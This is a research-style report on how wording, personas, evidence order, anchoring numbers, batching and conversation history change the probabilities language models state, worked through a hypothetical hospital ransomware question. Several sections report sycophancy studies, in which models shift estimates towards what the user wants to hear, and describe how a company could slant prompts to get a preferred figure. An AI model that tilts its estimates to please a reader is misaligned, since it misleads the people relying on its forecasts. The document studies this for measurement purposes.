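Suppose someone runs many wordings of the hospital question five times each. The answers to any one wording have a variance of 100 (σ_S = 10 points), and the five-run averages have a variance of 40 across wordings. Sampling variance accounts for 100/5 = 20 of that 40, which leaves 20 for σ_P², the variance due to wording. The standard deviation due to wording is therefore about 4.5 points. Without subtracting the sampling variance, the estimate would be 6.3 points.

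Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, divide the variation in the same way for trivia questions. They sample answers to several paraphrases of a question, such as who became British prime minister after Arthur Balfour, and calculate what share of the total variation comes from the paraphrasing. Because the answers are names and phrases, they first convert each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Forecasts don't need this step because stated probabilities are already numbers.

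### When the words change the question

Ambiguous wording can change an estimate substantially, as the ransomware case from Lorenz and Fritz shows. The question concerned the amount a paying victim pays, $550,000, but most of their simulated experts started from $165,000, the average across all victims, including the 70% who pay nothing.

The table gives the median first-round estimates, in thousands of dollars, for attackers with help from the weakest and the strongest AI system in the study. The human experts saw only the original wording and read it as intended.

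| Panel | Weakest AI system, original wording | Weakest, clarified | Strongest AI system, original wording | Strongest, clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 180 | 575 | 220 | 700 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 575 | 575 | 1,000 |
| Human experts | 550 | | 750 | |

Clarifying the wording closed the gap between GPT-5.1 and the human experts, but it closed the gap for Opus only with the weakest AI system. With the strongest, the clarification moved the Opus panel's estimate from $175,000 below the experts' to $250,000 above it. The panel's estimates tend to rise a lot when the AI system is strong, which the low starting point under the original wording had obscured.

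A prompt can also leave unclear what a probability assumes. If a gang has a 20% chance of locking a hospital's records, and the hospital has a 30% chance of paying once they are locked but won't pay otherwise, then "What is the probability that the hospital pays a ransom?" has two possible answers. The answer is 30% if the question assumes the records are already locked, and 6% if it doesn't.

Misreadings of this kind leave a pattern that shows up in the individual answers but not in their average. GPT-5.1's five first-round estimates for the weakest AI system were $171,000, $180,000 (three times), and $560,000. The answers formed two groups, and their average of $254,000 was wrong under both readings.

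The written explanations were a less reliable guide. In their reasoning, all the GPT-5.1 experts noticed the inconsistency, and one also gave the calculation in its explanation. The Opus experts never mentioned it in their explanations, and the researchers found the $165,000 only in the longer reasoning that came before. Discussion made the Opus panel's estimates worse, because the one expert who had read the question correctly saw a summary of the other estimates and lowered its figure from $575,000 to $275,000 on the grounds that it was an outlier.

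### A test for equivalent prompts

The earlier test, whether a well-informed person would have to give the same answer to both prompts, leaves room for argument. For questions that resolve, Paleka and colleagues use a stricter test, under which both questions must always resolve the same way. A pair fails if there is a possible course of events in which one answer is yes and the other is no. They had a language model check every pair and discarded those that failed.

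Paraphrases that change a question's meaning are easy to miss. One pair of questions in Fluri and colleagues' paper asks whether the Cavendish banana's share of world exports will fall below 50%, "by 2035" in one version and "before 2035" in the other. If the share first dropped below half in June 2035, some readers would answer yes to the first and no to the second. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overlooked some faulty paraphrases.

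The hospital question never resolves, so the test needs a different form. Any such probability can be written as a fraction, with the cases that the question covers at the bottom and those that count as success at the top. Two prompts are equivalent if they put the same cases in both places:

- "Attempts to attack" adds failed attempts to the bottom, so it is a different question.
- "Disrupts the hospital" adds attacks that shut down the phones but leave the records alone to the top, so it is also different.
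- "Patient files" in place of "patient records" changes neither, unless the briefing distinguishes between them.

As with personas, instructions must add no new facts and must still ask for a best estimate. "Start from the base rate" meets both conditions. "Start from the base rate of 5%" adds a fact, and "give a cautious estimate" fails the second condition because a careful person might deliberately move the number above or below their best estimate.

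Whoever applies the test should do so before seeing any answers. Almost any two sentences differ slightly in meaning, so if the company saw the answers first, it could find a reason to reject every wording that gave a high figure.

### Is prompt sensitivity an artefact?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity to wording reported in earlier studies comes from rigid scoring. Scoring software often compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, or looks for an exact phrase, and can mark a correct answer wrong because the model phrased it differently.

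One study tested seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 prompt templates for each set. On one set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each answer was correct in substance, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

This explanation applies only weakly to stated probabilities, because software can extract the number from "Forecast: 20%" without judging what the answer means. It could still misread "0.5", which could mean 50% or half a percent, but a fixed answer format like the one in Schoenegger and colleagues' study largely prevents such errors.

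Accuracy can also stay stable while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each set, and on 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was right. For the difficult science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the figure was 48%. As in the forecasting study, changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out in the average. Marking answers right or wrong also doesn't capture smaller changes in a probability estimate, such as from 20% to 30%.

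Ambiguous questions are a more plausible source of apparent sensitivity in forecasts. If a question has two readings and the model only slightly favours one, a harmless edit can switch it to the other. More precise wording can narrow the range of answers. In the ransom estimates for the weakest AI system, the five first-round GPT-5.1 answers ranged from $171,000 to $560,000 under the original wording, and from $550,000 to $575,000 after the clarification.

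That case was unusually favourable, because the briefing contained the right starting figure and the weakest system added little to it. For the strongest system, the experts had to judge how much AI would help, and Opus's answers still ranged from $900,000 to $1.4 million with the clarified wording. The hospital question requires the same kind of judgment, so much of the spread would probably remain even if the wording were perfectly clear.

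## How much do personas and stated audiences change the answer?

A persona is a description of the person the model should answer as, such as "You are a malware analyst". Researchers use personas to get a range of opinions from one model, hoping to imitate a panel of experts. In risk estimates by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the choice of expert persona changed stated probabilities by only about 2 to 3 points, and some of that was probably chance. Telling a model that its reader wants reassurance can apparently change its estimates far more, but the evidence for the size of that effect is weak.

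### How a simulated expert panel works

Simulated panels copy the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Each expert gives an estimate with written reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz note that a three-round study with human experts typically takes three to four months.

In their version, a language model plays every part. For the hospital question, it would work like this:

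1. Five runs receive the same briefing and question, but each has a different persona: a defensive security specialist, a malware reverse engineer (who takes malicious software apart to see how it works), an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
2. Each run gives an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons.
3. Another run acts as mediator. It summarizes the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing them to anyone.
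4. Each simulated expert reads the summary and confirms or revises its estimate.
5. The researchers combine the final estimates, usually by taking the mean or median.

This takes 11 model requests per question. A GPT-5.1 panel answered five questions about malware in five minutes for a total of $1.69, so someone who disliked the result could easily afford to run the whole panel again.

### One estimate from each of five personas

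Murray and colleagues use a simpler procedure. Their nine models of cyberattacks need thousands of estimates, and one model alone required 50 from each human expert per round. They therefore gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same five personas, which Lorenz and Fritz later adapted, and collected one round of answers. In early tests, a second round had not significantly improved the estimates.

Each persona is a short profile with a background, a focus, a way of analyzing problems and a line labelled "Bias". The defensive specialist has ten years' experience in a security operations centre, and its bias line reads "Conservative estimates on attacker capabilities".

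One human cybersecurity expert then checked all the model's estimates of how much AI would help attackers, looking for implausible values. In the companion methodology paper, Murray and colleagues tested this kind of review by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities an expert was checking in a risk model without AI. He objected to all three. But a reviewer who rejects absurd figures might still accept both the company's 12% and the campaigner's 31% as plausible.

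In the companion paper, the researchers set the temperature to 1.0 to make the answers more varied and used the mean of the five estimates as the final figure. They chose five detailed profiles over the 50 brief ones in an earlier study because 50 runs per estimate would have cost too much.

As with wordings, one run per persona is not enough to separate the persona's effect from chance. If the model gives 18% with the compliance officer persona and 26% with the malware engineer persona, two runs with the compliance officer persona might differ just as much.

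### Personas, models and human panels

Lorenz and Fritz compared the effect of changing the persona with that of changing the model. The first four rows below come from their repeat of Murray and colleagues' ransomware study. The rest come from their repeat of an earlier study in which two panels of human experts estimated the chance that attackers with AI help could develop a piece of malware.

| Comparison | Average difference (points) |
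|---|---|
| Different personas, same model, before feedback | 2.4 |
| Different personas, same model, after feedback | 0.5 |
| Same persona, different models, before feedback | 4.8 |
| Same persona, different models, after feedback | 4.4 |
| Expert personas or superforecasters, GPT-5.1 | 3.0 |
| Expert personas or superforecasters, Opus 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Two panels of human experts | 16.6 |

If 2.4 points is the average gap between two personas' answers, the answers have a standard deviation of about 2 points from persona and chance combined. That is less than the run-to-run spread of the forecasting systems described earlier. One likely reason is that the briefing gave a baseline figure for every quantity, so all the simulated experts started from the same numbers.

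In the comparison above, replacing the five security experts with five identical personas of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, moved the panels' estimates by 3.0 and 1.9 points. Chance could explain shifts of this size. If single answers to the malware questions had a standard deviation of 6 points, two panels of five with the same personas would differ by about 3 points on average, ignoring the effect of feedback. With a standard deviation of 4 points, they would differ by about 2.

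Feedback nearly eliminated the differences between personas but hardly reduced the gap between models. This is to be expected, because each simulated expert read a summary of other answers from the same model, either GPT-5.1 or Opus.

The gap between models was largest when the panels estimated a count. The briefing gave 10 as the number of criminal groups carrying out a certain kind of attack, and the panels estimated how many there would be if attackers had the strongest AI system in the study. The final median was 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Opus, compared with 30 for the human experts. Both models used the same five personas and listed the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a saturated market. But GPT-5.1 compared the AI system to a fairly senior assistant, while Opus predicted it would make technical skills available to many more people.

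Opus also gave higher estimates than GPT-5.1 on the malware questions, so a campaigner who wanted a high number would gain more by choosing Opus than by choosing among the five personas.

The two human panels differed from each other far more than the simulated panels did when their personas changed. The simulated panels may reproduce very little of the disagreement among real experts, so their smaller differences do not show that they are more accurate.

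### Do expert personas add real diversity?

The largest test of personas in forecasting suggests that they add very little. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, using 2,368 personas with expertise in economics, and also ran it 100 times per round without a persona.

Forecasts of inflation in the following calendar year typically had a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points across personas, compared with 0.24 among the human forecasters. In a typical round, the middle half of the personas gave the same figure. The personas did not measurably improve accuracy, but Iadisernia and Camassa note that in an earlier study of the equivalent US survey, removing the personas reduced accuracy. That study had based its personas on the survey's real participants.

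These were forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment rather than probabilities of events. Every persona received the same central bank press release and current economic figures, whereas human forecasters bring their own data and models. Iadisernia and Camassa also kept only personas that another model had rated as neutral, which excluded, for example, an economist described as optimistic about US growth. The result therefore shows that neutral professional backgrounds hardly change the forecast, but not whether an optimistic or pessimistic persona would.

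Other comparisons with people had similar results. Murray and colleagues found less variation among their simulated experts than among human ones, which they say could reflect either genuine agreement or a lack of diversity. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) tested diversity more directly, with games in which players had to avoid giving the same answer. Even when given 50 personas based on the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of real participants, models did much worse than people at giving different answers.

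Personas have a clearer effect on the models' explanations. In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware panels, GPT-5.1 referred to its role or background in about 19% of its explanations and Opus in 10%, while the human experts never did. If a compliance officer persona writes about security controls and a malware engineer persona writes about code, their answers can look like two independent opinions even if both estimates are 20%.

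A persona might occasionally help by changing how the model reads an ambiguous question. In the ransom case, the defensive specialist was the only simulated expert in both panels to start from the intended figure. But this could be chance, because if one expert in each panel did so at random, it would be the same persona in both panels one time in five.

Personas can also affect accuracy. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), every version of an expert persona lowered scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test, and the shortest version lowered them the least. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025) reports that realistic personas, such as a human resources manager, produced better labour market forecasts than speculative ones. Neither result concerns the probability of a single event, but both are reasons to test a persona before assuming it adds expertise.

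### Telling the model what the reader wants to hear

A prompt can also describe the reader, as in "Your audience is a hospital manager." Adding "whom you are trying to reassure" also signals which answer would be welcome.

A small informal experiment, posted online in April 2025, tested this difference. Its author asked GPT-4o for the probability that "AI alignment will be solved before 2040" (roughly, that researchers will have found a way to make AI systems reliably do what people intend). The prompt named either a researcher or a policymaker as the audience, and either included or omitted the aim of reassuring them. The author ran each of the four versions eight times, in separate conversations.

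The estimates differed little between researcher and policymaker audiences, but asking the model to reassure them raised the estimate by nearly 30% for both. Repeating the question within a single conversation tended to lower the estimates if the prompt asked for reassurance and raise them if it did not, so it is not a substitute for separate runs.

The author doesn't say whether "30%" means percentage points or a relative increase, which affects how convincing the result is. If single answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two averages of eight runs has a standard error of 5 points. A shift of 30 points would be far too large to explain by chance. A relative increase of 30%, from 35% to about 45%, would be only about two standard errors.

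The experiment also used only one question, which was vague. A model responding to a reassurance cue can raise its answer by setting a lower bar for what counts as "solved", without assigning a higher probability to any particular event. The hospital question leaves less room for this because it specifies that the gang must lock the patient records. The experiment is therefore a reason to test reassurance cues, but its 30% is not a usable estimate of their effect on other questions.

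### Agreeing with the user or learning from the user

Research on sycophancy, models' tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, offers better ways to test such cues. One difficulty is that a user's opinion can be evidence. If a security analyst writes "I think this attack will succeed", a sensible reader might raise their estimate a little.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separate sycophancy from responses to evidence by comparing three versions of each prompt. One contains no opinion, another says that an unnamed person expects the outcome, and the last says that the user expects it. A shift when a third party holds the opinion may be a response to evidence, but any additional shift when the user holds it is a sign of sycophancy. They tested several models on predicting how conversations would end and on judging whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable,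 and found robust evidence of sycophantic shifts.

They also measure whether sycophancy makes the answers less consistent, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Suppose a model gives the hospital attack a 20% chance of success. It then says that 60% of successful attacks, but only 30% of failed ones, involve a hospital with outdated backups. If the briefing reveals that this hospital's backups are outdated, Bayes' rule gives the probability that follows from the model's own figures:

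(0.60 × 0.20) / (0.60 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.80) ≈ 33%

Suppose the correct probability that an attack succeeds is 33%. If the model says 35% when the prompt contains no opinion and 50% when the user expects the attack to succeed, the user's opinion has increased its error from 2 points to 17. If the model had said 25% without the opinion, the same opinion might have moved it closer to 33%. Atwell and colleagues warn that sycophancy can accidentally reduce errors in this way when a model otherwise reacts too little to the evidence.

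*SWAY* (2026) uses prompts that push the model in opposite directions while keeping the content the same. It counts how often the model takes a given position, and calculates

S = log((P₊ + τ) / (P₋ + τ))

P₊ is the share of prompts on which the model takes the position when the wording leans towards it, P₋ is the share when the wording leans away from it, and τ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A score of zero means the direction of the wording made no difference. If the model takes the position 80% of the time when the wording leans towards it and 20% when it leans away, S is about 1.4 with natural logarithms.

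For stated probabilities, the difference between the two average answers is enough to measure the cue's effect. If answers to the hospital question average 15% over many runs when the model is asked for reassurance and 35% when it is asked for a warning, the gap due to the cue is 20 points.

### Why a directional cue is more useful than a job title

If the company tries five job titles on the hospital question, it won't know in advance which will give the lowest figure. The pattern may not hold for another model, since replacing the experts with superforecasters moved GPT-5.1's and Opus's estimates in different directions. If the answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the lowest of the five will typically be only 2 or 3 points below their average.

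Asking a model to reassure hospital managers pushes its estimate in a predictable direction. The company could include that request in every run, publish the average of 100 runs, and truthfully say that it hadn't left any out.

Anyone who sees the prompt can object to such a cue. A persona is acceptable only if the model is still asked for its best estimate, and a request for reassurance asks for something else. A job title is compatible with asking for a best estimate, so the company would do better to hide the cue in the description of an expert.

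The "Bias" lines in Murray and colleagues' profiles show how easily a description can imply a higher or lower estimate, although the researchers included them to vary the panel rather than to obtain a particular number. It can also be unclear which direction a description implies. A specialist who makes "conservative" estimates of attackers' capabilities might doubt the attackers' skill and give a low probability, or might err on the side of caution and give a high one. The compliance officer's bias line, which begins "Risk-averse", is similarly ambiguous.

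A company could write five profiles that all lean the same way and describe the result as the view of five simulated security experts. Feedback would not correct the bias, because each expert would read a summary of answers with the same slant. Reversing the lines that give each expert a bias and running the panel again would reveal the problem. If the average rose from 15% to 30% with the same job titles, those lines would explain the difference.

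Outsiders can run this test only if they have the full text of the personas, because job titles can be misleading even when nobody intends it. In Murray and colleagues' published list, one profile is headed "Security Software Developer" but describes a compliance officer.

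## How much do the order of the evidence and the surrounding text change the answer?

A company could bias a model's estimate more easily by choosing the order of the facts than by slanting its expert profiles. Anyone who reads the prompt could notice a slanted profile, but some fact has to come first, so no order looks suspicious.

In a 2026 experiment, moving one strong piece of evidence to the front of a list changed the probabilities stated by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 by less than 2 percentage points on average, but shifts on single questions were several times larger. Numbers and other questions in the prompt can also change an answer, as can earlier conversation turns. Most research on these effects measures labels, quantities or accuracy rather than probabilities.

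### Why the order should not matter

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, and a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25 (0.20/0.80). Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the evidence is if the attack succeeds as if it fails. Suppose the hospital's backups are outdated (likelihood ratio 3) and the gang's last two attacks failed (likelihood ratio 0.5):

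- Backups first: 0.25 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.375
- Gang's record first: 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.375

Both orders end at 27%, although the estimate after the first fact is 43% in one order and 11% in the other. If the two facts are related, the ratio for the later fact depends on the earlier one, but the final probability is still the same in both orders.

The rule doesn't apply when the order itself carries information. "The hospital lost its backups" followed by "The hospital restored its backups" describes a safer hospital than the same sentences reversed. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) therefore average only over orders that preserve the relevant information. Dating every item often solves the problem, because the items can then appear in any order. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) describes tests that give each reading a clock time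 and vary whether the more recent source comes first.

### Moving one piece of evidence

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of evidence changes the probabilities that models state. A typical hypothesis was that a drug raises the activity of a gene in a particular line of cancer cells. The prompt listed ten experimental results, one that strongly supported the hypothesis and nine that were neutral padding. The researchers put the strong result first, fourth, seventh or tenth and kept the padding in the same order. They then compared the answer when the strong result came first with the average answer for the other three positions. They used 256 hypotheses from each of three fields of biology.

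They report shifts in decibans, a log-odds unit. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, and one deciban multiplies them by 1.26, which moves a probability near 50% by about 6 points. Ibis0 is the open model Qwen3 with further training on this task.

| Model | Average shift when the evidence comes first (decibans) | The same shift near 50% (points) | Implied standard deviation of single shifts (decibans) |
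|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | +5.8 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | +4.0 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | +1.2 | 1.3 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | +1.0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | −0.2 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −1.6 | 1.3 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | −1.6 | 0.9 |

A positive figure means early evidence counts for more (primacy), and a negative figure means later evidence does (recency). Only the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol includes zero.

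The last column is calculated here from the width of the published 95% intervals, which depends on how much the shift varies between the 768 hypotheses. As with instructions, large shifts in opposite directions can average out to a small one. A shift of 3.7 decibans multiplies the odds by 2.3, which takes a forecast from 10% to 21%. For Opus 5, the corresponding change is from 10% to 13%.

These spreads also include the variation between identical runs. The Ibis0 classifier has almost no such variation because it calculates its probability directly instead of writing it. Its shifts still had a standard deviation of 2.8 decibans, so order alone can have effects of this size, at least in that model.

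For models that write their answers, the natural control is to rerun the prompt with the evidence in the same order. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses a similar control to study the effect of removing news articles from 354 forecasting prompts. The researchers averaged three answers per prompt, reran the original prompts for comparison, and counted a shift of more than 5 points as clear influence. If σ_S were 7 points, two three-run averages from an identical prompt would differ by more than 5 points 38% of the time.

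Other experiments are evidence that order effects exist, but they don't show how large the effects are in forecasts. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) showed models such as GPT-4o a few points on an unknown curve and had them predict the rest without written reasoning. A conventional statistical model reached the same final state whatever the order of the points, but the language models did not. Their confidence, measured by next-word probabilities, often fell before recovering, and it reached its minimum earlier when the most informative points came first.

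*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) tested forecasting systems by planting misleading articles among the news they retrieve. Articles near the top of the search results moved the forecasts more than lower-ranked ones did. But articles that matched the question more closely also had more effect, so position may not explain the difference.

### Updates that can be predicted

Bayesian updating can also be tested without reordering the evidence. A rational forecaster who expects the next piece of evidence to raise their estimate should raise it now, so the current estimate should not predict the direction of the next change. This is called the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests it on a set of questions, including forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, by fitting a line to the change in the estimate against the initial estimate. The slope should be zero. A positive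 slope suggests that the model entrenches its initial view, and a negative slope suggests that it overreacts.

Run variance alone can produce a negative slope. If a model's long-run average is 20% but its first answer is 30%, a separate second run will probably give a lower answer even without new evidence. For a set of questions whose long-run averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, a σ_S of 7 points gives a slope of −49/149, or about −0.33. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) warns that such tests need a correction for noisy estimates. A slope of zero would not rule out order effects, because the test uses only one order of the evidence.

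### Balancing the order

Suppose the hospital briefing contains four facts, each of which should change the log-odds of a successful attack by a fixed amount:

- A: the backups are outdated (+1.0)
- B: the staff have had security training (−0.5)
- C: the hospital's network has separate zones (−0.5)
- D: the gang has locked other hospitals' records (+0.5)

The four facts should raise the estimate from 20% to 29%. If a model gave the facts at either end 20% too much weight and the two in the middle 20% too little, it would answer 40% for the order ABCD and its reverse, DCBA, but 20% for BADC and its reverse, CDAB. The campaigner can use the first pair and the company the second, and both can truthfully say they balanced the order. The average over all four orders is 30%.

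Igoe and colleagues found that, in one version of Ibis0, evidence placed last raised the stated probability as much as evidence placed first, so comparing only those two positions would have shown no effect of order.

| Method | Orders | What it balances | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order and its reverse | 2 | Which fact in each pair comes first | Whether a fact is at an end or in the middle |
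| ABCD, BADC and their reverses | 4 | The above, and every fact's position | Which facts are neighbours (A is never next to C, nor B next to D) |
| Random sample | Any number | Everything, on average | Chance imbalances |
| All possible orders | 24 | Positions, pairs and neighbours | Anything that is the same in every order |

With four different orders chosen at random, there is a 29% chance that a particular fact never comes first. Larger samples reduce this risk. For long briefings, sampling is the only option, because ten facts can be arranged in 3.6 million orders. Whichever method the company uses, it should choose the orders before it sees any answers.

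Averaging over all 24 orders of the evidence does not remove the effects of wording, persona or any number that appears in every version. It also does not remove errors in how the model combines facts. Igoe and colleagues paired a supporting result with an equally strong opposing one and averaged over both orders. For Opus 5, the joint effect still differed from the sum of the two separate effects by 1.55 decibans, or about 9 percentage points near 50%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was 0.26 decibans.

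### A number in the prompt

People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, which psychologists call anchoring. Forecasting prompts often contain numbers that could act as anchors. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), prompts included data from prediction markets, and most models' forecasts stayed close to the market's. Staying close can be sensible, because a market price summarizes what many traders know. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the crowd's estimate as the most powerful single input for market questions.

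To separate anchoring from sensible use of information, researchers can attribute the same number to different sources. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, uses 50 factual questions with numerical answers. Each prompt includes a number that is 1.5 times too high or too low and attributes it to either an unrelated random-number generator or a reliable reference source. Jhang computes an index by dividing the gap between the model's answers after seeing the high and low numbers by the gap between those numbers, both on a logarithmic scale.

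For probabilities, log-odds can replace logarithms. If answers to the hospital question average 18% after the prompt displays 10%, and 25% after it displays 40%, the answer moves 0.42 in log-odds while the displayed number moves 1.79, so the index is about 0.23. A value of 0 means the number had no effect, and 1 means the answer moved as far as the number did. An index of 0.23 would be pure anchoring if the number were random, but it could be reasonable if the number came from a good source.

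Earlier studies that Jhang reviews report conflicting results for newer models. One found that larger models and reasoning models were less susceptible to anchoring, while another found that stronger GPT models remained anchored even when told to ignore the number. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a model with low confidence stays susceptible even when its answer is accurate. These findings concern numerical estimates in general, but they suggest that questions without a settled answer, like the hospital question, are more susceptible to anchoring.

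A baseline that appears in every prompt, like those in Murray and colleagues' study, could bias every run in the same direction if it is badly chosen. Alur and colleagues instead kept market prices out of the prompt and combined them with the forecast afterwards. On a set of heavily traded markets, where the price was more accurate than their system, the best combination gave about a third of the weight to the system's forecast and outperformed either one alone. They needed known outcomes to find the weights. For the hospital question, the company could at least publish results with and without the baseline.

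### Several questions in one prompt

Asking many questions in one prompt saves money, but the answers can then affect one another. *Organizing LLM Inference for Aggregate Predictions from Behavioral Data* (Gupta and Kamble, 2026) measured this effect in probability estimates. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, read records of online shopping sessions and estimated the probability of a purchase or of adding a product to the cart. For each of 2,000 products, the models judged 80 sessions, either in 80 separate prompts or all in one.

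The individual probabilities from the two methods agreed closely, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.93. But when the 80 probabilities for each product were averaged, the rankings from shared prompts were less accurate, with an average loss in rank correlation of 0.10 to 0.16. On one of the two datasets, 11% to 30% of the difference between the methods came from a shift that affected all the answers in a prompt equally and was unrelated to the product's actual sales. If such a shift made up 10% of the variance in the answers, averaging 80 answers from one prompt would reduce noise only about as much as averaging nine independent answers. Gupta and Kamble ran the shared prompt once per product, so they can't tell whether the shift would change on a rerun.

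In a different task, models ranked 40 products better when one prompt contained all the summaries than when each summary had its own prompt. This held for all 15 combinations of model and outcome, probably because the other summaries provided information about what was typical for the store. A better ranking does not guarantee a better estimate for one hospital, because raising every estimate by ten points can make the estimates less accurate without changing the ranking.

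Asking for related probabilities in one prompt can also make the answers more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. For example, the probability that the gang locks the records and demands a ransom cannot be higher than the probability that it locks them, and the model can take this into account when one prompt asks for both. Lei and Cooper found that predictions made together formed smoother curves but fitted the observed points less well. In Jhang's tests with three options that covered every possibility, asking for all three probabilities together and rescaling them reduced one measure of error without a confirmed gain in accuracy.

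When a model gives five estimates in one answer, it writes each one after seeing the ones before it, so the answer is not equivalent to five separate runs. In Jhang's experiment, asking the model to attach a weight to each estimate increased its average error on probability calculations by 2.75 points.

Most other work on batches measures labels. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had small open models judge harmful comments and grade students' short answers in batches of 25. Moving the same items to new random batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions for five models, and 6% to 15% for four somewhat larger ones. These figures don't translate directly into points of probability, because a tiny change can flip a borderline decision. In Xie and Alanwar's statistical model, a context effect that accounts for only 1% of the variance in the underlying scores can flip 4.5% of decisions.

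Taking a majority vote over nine orderings of the items within each batch still left 52% to 60% of the changes between batches, partly because reordering doesn't change which items share the prompt. The majority verdict over 15 random batches differed from the verdict when the item was judged alone in 8% to 18% of cases. Asking the hospital question in a separate prompt avoids the problem.

### Earlier turns of the conversation

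Earlier questions and answers usually stay in the text that the model continues. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures their effect by comparing answers to the same question with and without that history. The history may contain deliberate persuasion or only ordinary reading and research.

In *AMEL* (2026), 12 models judged items after a series of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts. Their judgments moved towards the more common verdict by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and five earlier turns had as much effect as 50. Even a balanced history made "no" more likely. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a much larger effect, with accuracy falling from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Replacing the dialogue with a verified summary of the current state raised accuracy over 100 turns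 by 55 percentage points for Llama-3 70B and 59 for Gemma 3 12B.

Neither experiment measured stated probabilities. The closest evidence is the informal GPT-4o experiment on AI alignment, in which repeating the question within one conversation shifted the estimates. A company could exploit this effect by asking about several well-defended hospitals first and publishing only its final message and the reply. Starting a new conversation for every run prevents earlier questions and answers from shifting the estimate. If the question depends on earlier results, every run can include the same written summary of them.

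## Which of these shifts does averaging remove, and which does it leave?

Averaging repeated runs of the hospital question removes the chance differences between them. Removing the effects of wording, persona and order requires averaging over many wordings, personas and orders, because every run of a single prompt shares that prompt's bias. Averaging cannot remove a mistake that the model makes under every prompt.

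### A model for one question

Each answer to a question is the sum of three parts:

answer = common value + prompt effect + run noise

The common value μ is the average the model's answers would approach over unlimited runs of every acceptable prompt. The prompt effect is the difference between one prompt's long-run average and μ, so it is the same in every run of that prompt. The prompt effect averages zero across acceptable prompts and has variance σ_P², while run noise averages zero across runs and has variance σ_S².

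Suppose someone draws J prompts at random from the acceptable ones, runs each R times, and averages all the answers. The result is a protocol estimate, which means a single number obtained by combining R runs of each of J prompts under a rule fixed in advance. It averages J independent prompt effects, which add σ_P²/J to its variance, and JR independent noise terms, which add σ_S²/(JR):

variance of the protocol estimate = σ_P²/J + σ_S²/(JR)

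Running each prompt more times shrinks only the second term, so with a single prompt the variance never falls below σ_P², however large R is. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, separates the same two sources of variance and notes that repeating a query averages over only the sampling randomness.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that the prompts are chosen at random. If the company writes ten prompts that all encourage a low answer, the average of the answers approaches the company's preferred value instead of μ. The formula also covers personas and orders of evidence if they are chosen at random for each prompt along with its wording.

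| What shifts the answer | What averages it out |
|---|---|
| Random word choices within a run | More runs, of the same prompt or of others |
| Wording, persona or order of evidence | More wordings, personas or orders |
| The choice of model | More models, as far as their errors differ |
| A number, cue or ambiguity in every prompt | Nothing, as long as every prompt contains it |
| A mistake common to all models | Nothing |

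### A pilot worked by hand

The following pilot is invented. Someone writes three versions of the hospital prompt and runs each four times.

| Prompt | Answers (%) | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 14, 22, 18 | 16 | 26.7 |
| B | 20, 26, 18, 24 | 22 | 13.3 |
| C | 12, 8, 16, 20 | 14 | 26.7 |

1. **Run noise.** Prompt A's answers differ from their mean by −6, −2, +6 and +2. The squares add up to 80, and dividing by 3 (one less than the number of answers) gives a variance of 26.7. The three prompts' variances average 22.2, so σ_S is about 4.7 points.
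2. **Raw spread of the prompt means.** The means 16, 22 and 14 have a variance of 17.3, or a standard deviation of 4.2 points.
3. **Subtraction.** Each mean still contains the noise of four runs, with a variance of 22.2/4 = 5.6. Taking that from 17.3 leaves 11.8, so σ_P is about 3.4 points.

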